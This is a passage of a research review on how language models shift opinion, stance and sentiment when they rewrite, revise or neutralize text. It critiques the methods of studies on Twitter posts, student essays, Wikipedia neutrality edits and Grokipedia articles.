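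A liberal slant can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma's rewrites became more favourable to both Clinton and Trump. Models may also be softening hostility. Many posts against a politician or a movement are insults, and a polite version of an insult is a weaker attack. In posts about atheism, the mockery often comes from the atheist side. For example, Gemma rewrote a post saying that Jesus "wasn't real" as one about how his story continues to inspire people. If softening is the cause, hostile posts should shift more than polite posts with the same stance, which researchers could check with the existing data.

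Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked five of the models to state their beliefs about each topic, and scored these statements in the same way. Across models and Twitter topics, the correlation between a model's stated opinion and the bias it introduced was 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation. The correlation also rests on only six topics, on which the models behaved alike, so there are fewer independent observations than data points. The clearest exception was atheism, which the models favoured in their own statements but tended to move against in their rewrites. Asking a model for its opinions is therefore a poor substitute for checking its edits.

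### Classifiers built on human posts

All the scores depend on averages of human writing. The five classifiers together labelled 86.6% of the Twitter posts and 90.1% of the arguments correctly. For abortion, the researchers also used the averages from one dataset to classify the other, and accuracy was still 83 to 84%, so the method also works across tweets and formal sentences. But people wrote both datasets, so none of these checks measures how well it works on model prose.

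As with the stance scores for the shelter, a model that only tidied the grammar could seem to change a post's stance if one side's posts are better written. The direction of this error could differ by topic, because each topic has its own pair of averages, so the opposite result for atheism doesn't rule it out. Many of the posts "against" atheism are Bible verses and expressions of thanks, which may be closer to a model's usual style than the posts on the other side.

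As a check, the researchers told Gemma 3 12B to hold views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, in seven steps. Rewrites became more favourable to Clinton and less favourable to Trump as the instruction became more liberal, and the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed under conservative instructions. This is good evidence that the scores respond to opinion. It doesn't show that a score of zero bias means no change, because scores that were all too high by the same amount would shift in the same way.

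The scores also measure how confidently the classifiers place a text on one side, which isn't quite the same as the strength of its opinion. If two posts express equally firm support, the clearer one will probably score closer to 1. But greater clarity alone would raise the scores of supporting posts and lower those of opposing posts, so it can't easily explain a shift in the same direction for both.

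Errors of this kind could plausibly create or hide a small average bias. They are a much less likely explanation for Gemma's reversals on feminism, where its rewrites switched sides for 61% of opposing posts and under 1% of supporting ones. People would have to label a sample of rewrites for each topic, without seeing the originals, to establish whether the smaller shifts are real. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest involving human participants.

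### Essays revised by people and by models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares revisions by models with revisions by people, which help show how much a revision normally changes a text. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers then gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to revise.

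Abdulhai and colleagues then computed an embedding of every draft and projected the embeddings onto a plane. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, mostly in the same direction, and into a region where no human essay lay. They report that this happened even when they asked the models for minimal edits or only grammar corrections.

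The prompts make that finding less surprising. For "minimal" edits, the model was told to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which allowed it to change every sentence. For grammar edits, it was told to fix only grammar, but in the main comparison it also received the expert's comments, many of which concerned claims and evidence. Grammar edits changed the essays much less without those comments. On one embedding model, adding the comments raised the average shift from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. On another, grammar edits without comments shifted essays by 0.039 and 0.051, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" rewrites. A writer who asks only for grammar corrections can therefore expect far less change than the study's summary suggests.

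A common shift in the essays' embeddings shows that the revisions have something in common, but not that the wording has become more approving or more critical. Embeddings also respond to length, vocabulary and formality, and the models made the essays more formal. In the general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and raised the share of adjectives by 57 to 90%. If all 86 essays lost their "I think" and gained some abstract nouns, their embeddings would move in a common direction without any change of opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues' scores are easier to interpret because they measure a direction defined by texts labelled as for or against.

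Comparing embeddings can also fail to detect a reversed claim. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America isn't ready for self-driving cars. Asked for a grammar edit, Claude wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, which is close to the opposite. It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready but dropped "perhaps". As with other negated statements, the embeddings of the original and the edit are probably close together, but an annotator using Appraisal theory would notice the change immediately.

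Word counts are more relevant to evaluative language. Using a standard list of emotion words, Abdulhai and colleagues found that general revisions by models contained 37 to 54% more positive words than the drafts and 24 to 38% more negative ones. Human revisions changed most categories by less than 5%. The researchers suggest that the models reframe arguments in more optimistic terms. But negative words increased too, and part of both increases may come from denser prose, because a text with fewer pronouns has more room for the nouns and adjectives that make up most of such a list.

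Results for scientific prose are also mixed. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared papers from before and after ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5-turbo improve 3,000 passages. They found more anger-related words in both the later papers and the improved passages, but their results for trust-related words differed between the two.

The best-known figure from Abdulhai and colleagues, a rise of nearly 70% in neutral essays, comes from a different experiment, in which there was no original text to preserve. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the stance of each essay. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the assistant than among the 45 without access. This is a relative increase, so if 30%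 of the essays written without access had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been neutral.

Participants were randomly given access to the assistant but chose how much to use it. Only about half of the 55 with access were heavy users, and 12 didn't use it for their essay at all. People with no strong view about money and happiness may have been more willing to hand over the writing, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 with the 45 who had no access would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect. The heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, which is consistent with the model changing what they wrote but doesn't show that their opinions were different.

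### Polarity in improved arguments

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve the same student essays, other student essays and some very short arguments. They didn't tell the models to keep the meaning, so a change of tone is less clearly a fault here than in the Twitter posts. *CLEAR*'s 57 automatic measures include polarity, a sentiment score from −1 to +1. When a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters revised the texts, mean polarity fell slightly, from 0.1318 to 0.1139, so the texts stayed mildly positive on average.

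Huber and Niklaus also calculated each text's percentage change by dividing the change in polarity by the size of the original polarity. The mean was +628.55% and the median was −14.59%, from which they infer that positive changes are rare but strong. A simpler explanation is that some original polarities were close to zero, which inflates the percentages. A text that goes from 0.5 to 0.4 changes by −20%, but one that goes from 0.001 to 0.101, a change of the same size, changes by +10,000%. A single text among the 749 that rose from 0.00002 to about 0.1 would be enough to produce the reported mean. Huber and Niklaus do mention an essay whose original polarity was almost zero, and without it the average change for that group of essays is −11%. The median and the plain difference of 0.018 are therefore better figures to use than the mean percentage.

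Their counts and percentages don't match either. They report 335 negative shifts (46.16%), 203 neutral ones (26.40%) and 211 positive ones (27.44%), where a shift is neutral if it is smaller than 20% of the original polarity. The counts add up to 749, the number of English texts in the study, but as shares of 749 they are 44.7%, 27.1% and 28.2%. The printed percentages fit a total of 769 with 355 negative shifts, so somebody probably typed 355 instead of 335. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, since negative shifts clearly outnumber positive ones either way.

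Huber and Niklaus's conclusion that the texts moved toward neutral is less certain. A fall from 0.132 to 0.114 would also occur if the model made every text slightly more negative, including those that were already negative. To distinguish these explanations, they would have to report results for the originally negative texts separately. If those texts became less negative, the movement was toward neutral.

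The choice of measuring tool may matter too. On the 2021 essays, Abdulhai and colleagues found that positive words increased more, in percentage terms, than negative ones, while Huber and Niklaus found lower polarity. The models and prompts were different, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But Huber and Niklaus also found that sentiment rose strongly in their German texts, which they had to score with a different tool. Neither direction looks well enough supported to generalize about how models revise arguments.

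### Stance labels written out and read back

In *Stance Drift* (October 2026), Liu, Bien and colleagues found that stances moved toward the extremes. They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" through "neutral" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that stance. The same model then read the argument, with no memory of writing it, and chose the stance it expressed. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each stance on each of 112 propositions, with nine models.

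Their main measure is the stance preservation rate, the average probability that the stance read back is the one the model started from. Guessing would give 0.2. With the standard prompts, GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.686, and the newer GPT-5.4 reached only 0.593.

| Original stance | Preserved by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
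| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

In about four-fifths of its failures, GPT-5.4 read an argument for a moderate stance as expressing the strong stance on the same side. It did this with about 82% of the moderate arguments. In most of the other failures, it read an argument for the neutral stance as taking a side. It rarely mistook one side for the other.

The researchers then told GPT-5.4 to compare its argument with the assigned stance and revise it if necessary, and to check its reading in a similar way. This raised the rate to 0.613. Phrasing the check from an impartial reviewer's point of view raised it to 0.637, and adding a medium amount of reasoning raised it to 0.775. With all three changes, GPT-5.4 still read about 30% of moderate stances as strong ones, and it preserved neutrality 61% of the time, down from 72% before the added reasoning.

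None of this tests paraphrase directly. A model given the label "agree" has to invent an argument, and 100 words of reasons on one side will easily sound like strong agreement. But a model paraphrasing "On balance I'd slightly prefer the shelter to stay open" can keep the writer's hedge.

Some of the drift also comes from how the model reads the arguments. Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". When the assigned stance was "disagree", the model consistently saw strong disagreement, but the majority of readers did not. For "agree", the fault was in the writing, since the majority read all 20 arguments as disagreeing with the proposition. Individual readers matched the majority 74% of the time and the model 47%, but this comparison favours the people because each reader's own label counted toward the majority. With only one proposition,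 and an unusual one for an AI system to argue about, these results show that both the writing and the reading can fail, but not how often each does.

### Neutral, one-sided or extreme

The studies differ in task and measure as well as in result.

| Study | Task | Measure | Apparent movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Improve a post and keep its meaning | Similarity to human posts for and against | To one side, depending on the topic |
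| Abdulhai and colleagues, user study | Help someone write an essay | Stance according to GPT-4o | To neutral |
| Huber and Niklaus | Improve an argument | Sentiment | Slightly toward neutral |
| Liu and colleagues | Write an argument from a label | Label chosen by the same model | To the extremes |

A move toward neutral and a move to one side can be the same process. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe a simple form of it in their theoretical work:

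y = mx + (1 − m)v

Here x is the opinion in the original, y is the opinion in the rewrite, and v is the opinion that the model treats as neutral. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original opinion that survives. Subtracting x from both sides gives the bias:

y − x = (1 − m)(v − x)

Texts below v therefore rise, texts above v fall, and a text exactly at v stays where it is.

Suppose m is 0.8 and v is 0.7, so that the model's neutral point is somewhat favourable to the topic. An opposing post at 0.2 becomes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, and a supporting post at 0.8 becomes 0.78. Both are now closer to the midpoint of 0.5, so a researcher who measures distance from the middle will correctly report that the model neutralizes opinions. But their average has risen from 0.50 to 0.54, and a researcher who measures direction will also be correct to report a bias in favour. If v were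 exactly 0.5, a balanced set of posts would move toward the middle without changing its average.

The formula also shows that the direction of a bias depends on the texts. With the same m and v, the average for a set of posts rises by 0.04 if it starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.02 if it starts at 0.8. Tsirtsis and colleagues balanced their sample between posts on both sides as far as the data allowed. Huber and Niklaus's texts were positive to begin with, so a pull toward any lower point would reduce their average.

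Random error in the scores can look like the pull toward the middle. If the true opinions in a set of posts have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, then the slope of y against x will be 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8, even if the model changed nothing. But the apparent v would be the average of the original posts, so this error produces no net shift. A one-sided shift is therefore better evidence of a real change than a movement toward neutral, provided that the classifiers score human and model prose the same way.

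No choice of v can produce movement toward both extremes. Pushing "agree" up to "agree strongly" and "disagree" down to "disagree strongly" widens the gap between them. In the formula, the gap between two rewrites is m times the gap between their originals, so with m below 1 the gap always shrinks. The formula is a simplification, and Tsirtsis and colleagues allowed the curves they fitted to their data to bend.

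The differences between the studies may be enough to explain the extreme results. Liu and colleagues' model started from a label with no hedges to preserve, and it rated its own argument as stronger than people did. Sentiment is different from stance, so *CLEAR* could find calmer wording in arguments whose stance had become stronger. The user study's three categories (for, against and neutral) can't show a change from moderate to strong agreement.

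One experiment could test these explanations. Researchers would have a model paraphrase human posts that readers had rated on a five-point scale, then ask new readers to rate the paraphrases without knowing their origin. If the new readers rated paraphrases of moderate posts as strong, paraphrasing itself would explain the shift to the extremes. If they didn't, the shift probably comes from writing to a label and from the model's reading.

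### Repeated rewriting

A text may go through a model more than once, for example when an assistant polishes a press release, a news site rewrites it and a reader asks for a simpler version. Small shifts could then add up. An early study by Perez and colleagues, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), had models pass messages along a chain. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that the changes accumulate in a particular direction. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) supports this for one quality, certainty, since claims that had become more certain than their source rarely went back.

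The linear formula predicts where such a chain would end. After n rewrites by the same model, the opinion is

v + mⁿ(x − v)

With m at 0.8 and v at 0.7 as before, the opposing post at 0.2 crosses the midpoint on the fifth rewrite, at 0.54, and reaches 0.65 on the tenth. The supporting post at 0.8 falls to 0.71 by the tenth. The two posts start 0.6 apart and end 0.06 apart. A bias of a few hundredths per rewrite, which few users would notice, could therefore matter a good deal in a long chain. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the same formula to model opinions in a network of people whose posts pass through an AI model.

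Liu and colleagues' results suggest that opinions would collect at the two ends of the scale instead of at one point in between. They propose treating a series of models as a Markov chain, in which the next stance depends only on the current one. If GPT-5.4's rates stayed the same at every step, a moderate "agree" would have about a 2% chance of staying unchanged through two steps, and "neutral" about a 3% chance through ten. "Agree strongly" would have a 96% chance of staying unchanged through ten steps, and "disagree strongly" an 83% chance.

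The two predictions can't both hold for the same task, so a chain of rewrites would be a more revealing test than a single one. Researchers could have a model paraphrase a few hundred posts ten times in a row, telling it each time to keep the meaning, and plot the opinions after each round. One cluster would support the pull toward v, and two would support polarization. The chain would also magnify scoring errors. After ten rewrites, very little human phrasing may be left for a classifier trained on human posts to recognize, so people would need to read at least the final versions.

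## Asking models to make text neutral

Neutralizing a text is supposed to change its judgments of people and events, so researchers need a standard other than the source to compare the result with. Most studies take one from Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors routinely remove loaded wording and note why.

### Wikipedia's edits as data

Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy asks editors to represent all significant views in reliable sources fairly, in proportion and without editorial bias. Editors who change a sentence to follow this policy often write "POV" or "NPOV" in their edit comments. For *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (2013), Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky used these comments to find edits that corrected bias. They searched the histories of 7,464 articles whose neutrality was disputed and kept 16,819 short edits.

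In a sample of 100 edits, they found two kinds of bias. Framing bias (57 edits) comes from subjective or one-sided words, so it is close to loaded wording and much narrower than Entman's concept of framing. Epistemological bias (43 edits) comes from words that make a claim seem more or less believable, often by presupposing that it is true. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) later added demographic bias, which covers assumptions about groups of people. The table gives examples from both studies.

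| Kind of bias | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, one-sided word | Israeli forces "liberated" eastern Jerusalem | "captured" |
| Framing, intensifier | "fantastic" reproductions of a painter's work | "accurate" |
| Epistemological, presupposes a claim | research "revealed" an effect of meditation | "indicated" |
| Epistemological, casts doubt on a claim | Kuypers "claimed" that the press is liberal | "stated" |
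| Epistemological, implies more than the bare act | Kelly "murdered" three policemen | "killed" |
| Demographic | a programmer spends "his" career in obscurity | "their" |

Some of these replacements are debatable. "Accurate" is also praise, and it makes a claim that "fantastic" didn't.

Whether a word is biased can depend on the claim that follows it. One editor replaced "pointed out" with "said" in a sentence about a disputed conspiracy theory. Another changed "clearly states" to "points out" in a sentence calling slavery a horrible and cruel practice. Recasens and colleagues explain that a verb that presupposes a claim is true is unbiased if people generally accept the claim. This makes a fixed word list unreliable. In 230 test sentences where an editor had changed one word, Wikipedia's list of words to avoid identified that word 10% of the time. The researchers' trained model identified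 it 34% of the time, and the most popular choice among ten crowd workers was right 37% of the time.

Pryzant and colleagues built a much larger collection, the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, from edits made between 2004 and 2019. It pairs about 181,000 sentences with the editors' versions. They labelled 500 pairs by hand and found that 58% corrected framing bias, 25% corrected epistemological bias, 12% corrected demographic bias and 6% didn't correct bias.

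The pairs gave researchers reference answers, but scoring a model against them is difficult. A common score, BLEU, measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference. When the editor had changed only one word, copying the biased sentence scored 91.3 out of 100, and the best system scored only 93.9. Counting exact matches gives no credit for copying, but it also rejects good alternatives. Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 of their systems' errors and found that 42% were changes that differed from the editor's. They judged 80% of those changes to be valid neutralizations.

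An edit is good evidence that somebody familiar with Wikipedia objected to a word. It is weaker evidence that the replacement is neutral, and little evidence about the rest of the sentence, which the editor may not have considered. Johnson and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's neutrality policy concerns the cumulative effect of many edits, so a single edit needn't be neutral in itself. The policy also requires editors to give each view due weight, meaning space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Pryzant and colleagues left out edits that changed more than one sentence or added references, which are the usual ways to correct an article's balance. Their corpus can therefore serve as a standard for the words that Wikipedia's editors find too slanted for an encyclopedia, but not for fair coverage of a dispute.

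### GPT-4 compared with Wikipedia's editors

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) used this corpus to test whether general-purpose models could apply the policy. The models tested (ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and GPT-4) date from early 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

The models first labelled 300 sentences as biased or neutral. Half were sentences as they stood before editors corrected them, and half were the corrected versions. Average accuracy was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best prompt reached 64%. Including the text of the policy made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83% of sentences as biased when given no examples, while Mistral-Medium labelled too many as neutral. The models also tended to label sentences as biased for merely reporting loaded words, such as one that said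 an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite".

These figures may understate the models' ability. If an editor removed one loaded word but missed another, the edited text still counts as neutral in the answer key, and a model that correctly flags the remaining word is marked wrong.

GPT-4 did better when told that a sentence was biased and asked to correct it. Across 200 sentences and four prompts, it removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were also removed by editors. With a simple prompt and an instruction to change as little as possible, the figures were 67% and 47%. On average, GPT-4 added 8.0 words and removed 5.8, while editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4.

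Both percentages count only removed words, so they don't reflect what GPT-4 added. For example, an editor deleted "noted" from a caption about "the noted photographer Mathew Brady", but one GPT-4 version described Brady as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is the same praise at greater length. Two of the researchers checked 48 of the rewrites and found unnecessary additions in 14, most often hedges or references to both sides, but no invented facts.

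Ashkinaze and colleagues also showed 147 American crowd workers pairs of corrections without saying who had written them. The workers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's changes to grammar and style influenced these choices, which would mean the workers partly mistook polished prose for neutral prose.

Sometimes GPT-4 arguably made the better edit. In one sentence that read like an advertisement, a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which sounds more certain, and GPT-4 changed it to "claims to treat". But "claimed" is one of the words that Recasens and colleagues list as casting doubt. GPT-4's version is an improvement only if the doubt is justified, which a reader can't tell from the sentence alone.

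### Giving models the policy

*Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 107 cases from the noticeboard where Wikipedia editors discuss neutrality disputes. Each case had a disputed sentence and an editor's description of the problem. The models rewrote the sentence, and a model then judged whether the rewrite had fixed the problem.

The researchers varied how much of the policy they gave the models. The usual method is to retrieve the passages closest in meaning to the sentence being rewritten. For a sentence calling Hamas a "militant organization", this retrieves advice on describing political movements but misses the relevant rule, which is that writers should attribute disputed descriptions to someone. Sun and colleagues therefore turned the 15,000-word policy into more than a hundred short rules, each with a condition and an action. A model checked every condition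 against the sentence, and the rewriting model received only the actions that applied, about 21 on average. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4.

| Guidance | Problems fixed | Content preserved (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 4.70 |
| 5 to 20 similar passages | 55.1–60.8% | 4.36–4.44 |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 4.24 |
| Only the rules that applied | 68.2% | 4.13 |

Any guidance from the policy helped a great deal. The advantage of selecting rules over supplying all of them is less certain, at 73 cases to 68. Even if the two methods had differed on only those five cases, the difference would fall just short of significance (p = 0.06).

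Models that fixed more problems preserved less content. The trade-off was sharper for Qwen3 30B, a smaller model. It fixed 6.5% of problems without guidance and 64.5% with selected rules, while its score for preserving content fell from 4.94 to 3.70. Without guidance, it probably left most sentences almost unchanged. Two people who rated 40 cases ranked the three kinds of guidance in the same order as the model judge.

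*TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) found that giving GPT-4o mini the policy and five examples improved its rewrites of English sentences on one measure but made almost no difference on another. The rewrites came much closer to the editors' versions, with BLEU rising from 0.34 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a classifier trained to recognize neutral style rated 91% of them as neutral, compared with 90% for a bare request to neutralize.

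Newer studies also test things that Wikipedia's edits can't show. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) evaluates its rewriting tool on 175 biased and 175 unbiased pieces of news text, so needless changes to neutral text count against it. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) changes the framing of a news text in a known way, keeps the facts the same, and asks models to undo the change. The original text serves as the answer key, so the test doesn't rely on an editor's taste. But it measures whether a model can restore the original, which may itself have been slanted.

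Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested whether having a model neutralize text changed its later decision. They wrote neutral and stigmatizing versions of clinical notes, with the same test results and vital signs. All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care after reading the stigmatizing versions. For each of four illnesses, the researchers then had the most affected model rewrite the notes neutrally before deciding. This helped less than having the model reason longer about the original notes. Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognize stigmatizing language, but the result could also arise if the rewrites lost useful clinical detail.

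Even the experts' neutral wording didn't always keep the facts. The neutral counterpart of one stigmatizing phrase, "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", is "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". This removes the blame, but it also omits that the patient runs out early and changes "frequently" to "sometimes".

### One neutralization scored three ways

A good neutralization removes loaded wording, keeps the facts and adds no new evaluation. These goals need separate scores, as a harsher version of the shelter story shows:

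"The council callously shuttered the shelter after a mere two complaints, dumping eleven residents on the street."

The loaded words are "callously", "shuttered", "mere" and "dumping". The sentence also reports six facts: the shelter closed, the council closed it, complaints came first, there were two of them, eleven people lived there, and they ended up on the street. Three possible neutralizations are:

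- **Careful:** "The council closed the shelter after two complaints, leaving eleven residents on the street."
- **Bureaucratic:** "The shelter was closed following community concerns, and eleven residents were transitioned out."
- **Light:** "The council shuttered the shelter after two complaints, dumping eleven residents on the street."

| Version | Loaded words removed | Facts kept | New evaluation |
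|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | None |
| Bureaucratic | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | Three changes |
| Light | 2 of 4 | 6 of 6 | None |

The bureaucratic version omits the council, the number of complaints and the street. It also adds evaluation. "Community concerns" makes two complaints sound like the opinion of a neighbourhood, "transitioned out" is a euphemism for losing a home, and omitting the council makes its responsibility less visible, which transitivity coding would show. This version would score as well as the careful one on a count of loaded words, and it might score better on sentiment because it sounds more pleasant.

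The measures that Ashkinaze and colleagues used would also miss much of this. Suppose the editor wrote the careful version. Not counting function words such as "the", the bureaucratic version removes eight words from the source, including all four that the editor removed. It would score 100% for removing the editor's words, and 50% of its own removals would match the editor's. Both figures are better than GPT-4's averages, although the bureaucratic version clearly favours the council.

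*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) describes a prompt that told OpenAI's o3-mini to make news headlines and descriptions less emotional and closer to a conservative style of communication. The prompt allowed passive constructions if they reduced perceived bias. One resulting headline says that Donald Trump's stance on the Civil Rights Act is "viewed as permitting discrimination", but not who views it that way. The description says that the White House intends to "simplify hiring regulations", which presents the policy favourably. This isn't a fair test of neutralization because the prompt asked for a conservative style, but it shows how a calmer text can acquire a new slant.

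### Competing standards of neutrality

Pryzant and colleagues' corpus includes a sentence about a man whose "exploitation of leased labor" lasted from 1874 until his death in 1894. An editor changed "exploitation" to "use". The sentence probably refers to convict leasing, in which states in the American South hired out prisoners to private businesses. Whether the edit made the sentence more neutral depends on which of three standards a reader applies.

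Under the first standard, a text is neutral if its words are nonjudgmental, so "use" is better. Readers can decide for themselves whether the practice was wrong, and writers don't have to settle moral questions. Annotators can also apply this standard to a sentence without researching its subject. Its weakness is that "use" applies equally to hiring willing workers and to forcing prisoners to work.

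The second standard is to represent each view in proportion to its prominence. If most reliable historians call the practice exploitation, an article that never says so misrepresents them. Johnson and colleagues stress that Wikipedia's policy requires editors to describe a controversy, not to find a middle ground. Writers who follow this standard rely on their sources rather than their own moral judgment, but those sources may share a bias. Researchers can't score it from one sentence either. One prompt in *WETBench* (2025), for instance, asks a model to neutralize a sentence or paragraph and indicate "the relative prominence of opposing views", but a single sentence rarely contains enough information to do this.

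The third standard is that a text should name a wrong plainly when the facts support it. Wikipedia's policy partly supports this by telling editors not to present facts as opinions. If the man made prisoners work without pay, "exploitation" is an accurate description that "use" would obscure. Changing "murdered" to "killed" omits that the killing was unlawful and deliberate, which a court may have established. The main objection is that people on every side of a dispute tend to see their own loaded words as plain descriptions, so somebody has to decide what the facts support.

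Writers can sometimes meet all three standards by replacing the judgment with the facts behind it, as in "He leased prisoners from the state and made them work without pay". But a model given only the original sentence would have to guess those facts, and many prompts rightly forbid it to add any. *The "10th Juror"* (2026) gives such a prompt for Dutch policy documents. The model must preserve all concrete facts "unless the factual wording itself is the biased framing". This exception leaves the model to decide when a fact counts as bias, and people would disagree about words like "exploitation".

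Each standard requires a different measurement.

| Standard | Is "use" an improvement? | What researchers need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nonjudgmental words | Yes | Loaded words before and after the rewrite |
| Fair proportion | It depends on the sources | How often reliable sources take each view, compared with the text |
| Plain naming | No, if the facts support "exploitation" | Whether the evidence supports the word, and what the replacement leaves out |

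Researchers can also measure fairness by asking people on each side of a dispute. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes that as many people as possible on each side should say an answer fairly includes their perspective, with equal approval rates on the two sides. This is easy to test, but it can favour vague wording. If 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of a text, it would score worse than a vaguer one that 55% of each side approve of, even if the first were more accurate.

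In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts developed a flowchart for judging whether a response is approximately neutral. It sorts prompts into types, such as factual questions, requests to argue for a position, and loaded prompts (those with false premises or pejorative framing), then applies different rules to each type. This accounts for the fact that the same answer can be neutral in reply to one question and slanted in reply to another. For example, a request to explain "why the council dumped its residents on the street" already contains a judgment that the model can repeat, question or ignore. A separate check looks for a lean to the left or right in American terms.

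The choice of standard also affects whether researchers notice a directional shift. Suppose a model changes "exploitation" to "use" when the employer is a respected politician but keeps it when the employer is a foreign company. Researchers who only counted loaded words would score the first case as a success and the second as a missed correction. They would have to swap the employers' names to find the unequal treatment, as in the earlier test with Biden and Trump.

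## Wording in deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers choose both the source text and the instruction. Companies seldom publish either for their products, so researchers studying deployed systems usually compare the output with the closest text they can get. They have done this for an AI-written encyclopedia, doctors' notes, explanations of social media posts, and answers to questions about the news. Each comparison leaves several possible causes for any difference in wording, and these causes vary from one comparison to another.

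### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles, using Wikipedia as only part of its source material. Wikipedia is still the obvious text to compare them with. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of the site's 885,000 articles and found that 56% carried a notice crediting Wikipedia. Most of these were close to the original. The rest were less similar, typically several times as long, and more likely to cite doubtful websites. Across the whole site, sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable made up 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.9% for the matching Wikipedia articles.

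If Grokipedia's biography of a politician is more favorable than Wikipedia's, the reason could be Grok's choice of words, a different set of sources, its greater length or xAI's instructions. Comparing the two finished articles can't separate these causes.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, compared the opening sections of 374 popular articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They split each opening into sentences and had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answer two questions about each sentence: whether it praises something or someone, and whether it focuses on a dispute rather than just mentioning one. An article's score is the share of its sentences that got a "yes".

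Rank correlations between the two encyclopedias' scores ran from 0.41, for conflict in US politics, to 0.65, for both measures in geopolitics. Rank correlation measures how similarly the two encyclopedias' scores order the articles, not whether one encyclopedia scores higher overall. If every Grokipedia article scored 0.1 above its Wikipedia counterpart, the correlation would be 1. Copied articles raise the correlation, and Hadad and colleagues found that popular pages are the most likely to be copies. Mistakes by the small model lower the correlation.

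Hadad and colleagues found that Grokipedia's openings on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Pete Hegseth and some of their allies contained more praise and less conflict than Wikipedia's. Their introduction, however, describes Grokipedia as more conflict-oriented and moralized, and the study did not measure moral language. They present these pages as outliers, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether Republican pages as a group had changed more than Democratic ones.

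The scores also depend on which facts a text includes, not just how it words them. Suppose four of the ten sentences in a politician's opening on Wikipedia are about disputes, a score of 0.4. If Grok keeps all ten sentences word for word and adds six plain ones about the politician's career, the score falls to 0.25, even though no wording has been softened. The longer version does give readers a different impression, but only because of the added sentences.

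Hadad and colleagues also used software to extract who acts on whom from the full articles, and whether each action was supportive, hostile or neutral. This method resembles transitivity coding. More than three-quarters of the most prominent people and organizations had nearly the same balance of support and hostility in both encyclopedias. But the software needs both an actor and a target, so it would skip a sentence like "The shelter was closed". The method therefore can't show whether Grok leaves out actors more often than Wikipedia's editors do.

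### Four judges with different thresholds

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, studied a later version of the site, which had much shorter articles. They collected 1,394 pairs of articles about people who served in national governments between 2016 and 2023. Four models, including Grok, read each article in full and rated it on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the person (−2) to strongly biased in favour (+2). In the table, the average distance from neutral ignores the direction of the bias.

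| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Distance from neutral, Wikipedia | Distance from neutral, Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.7% | 15.2% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Grok 4 | 70.0% | 65.6% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 86.7% | 79.2% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
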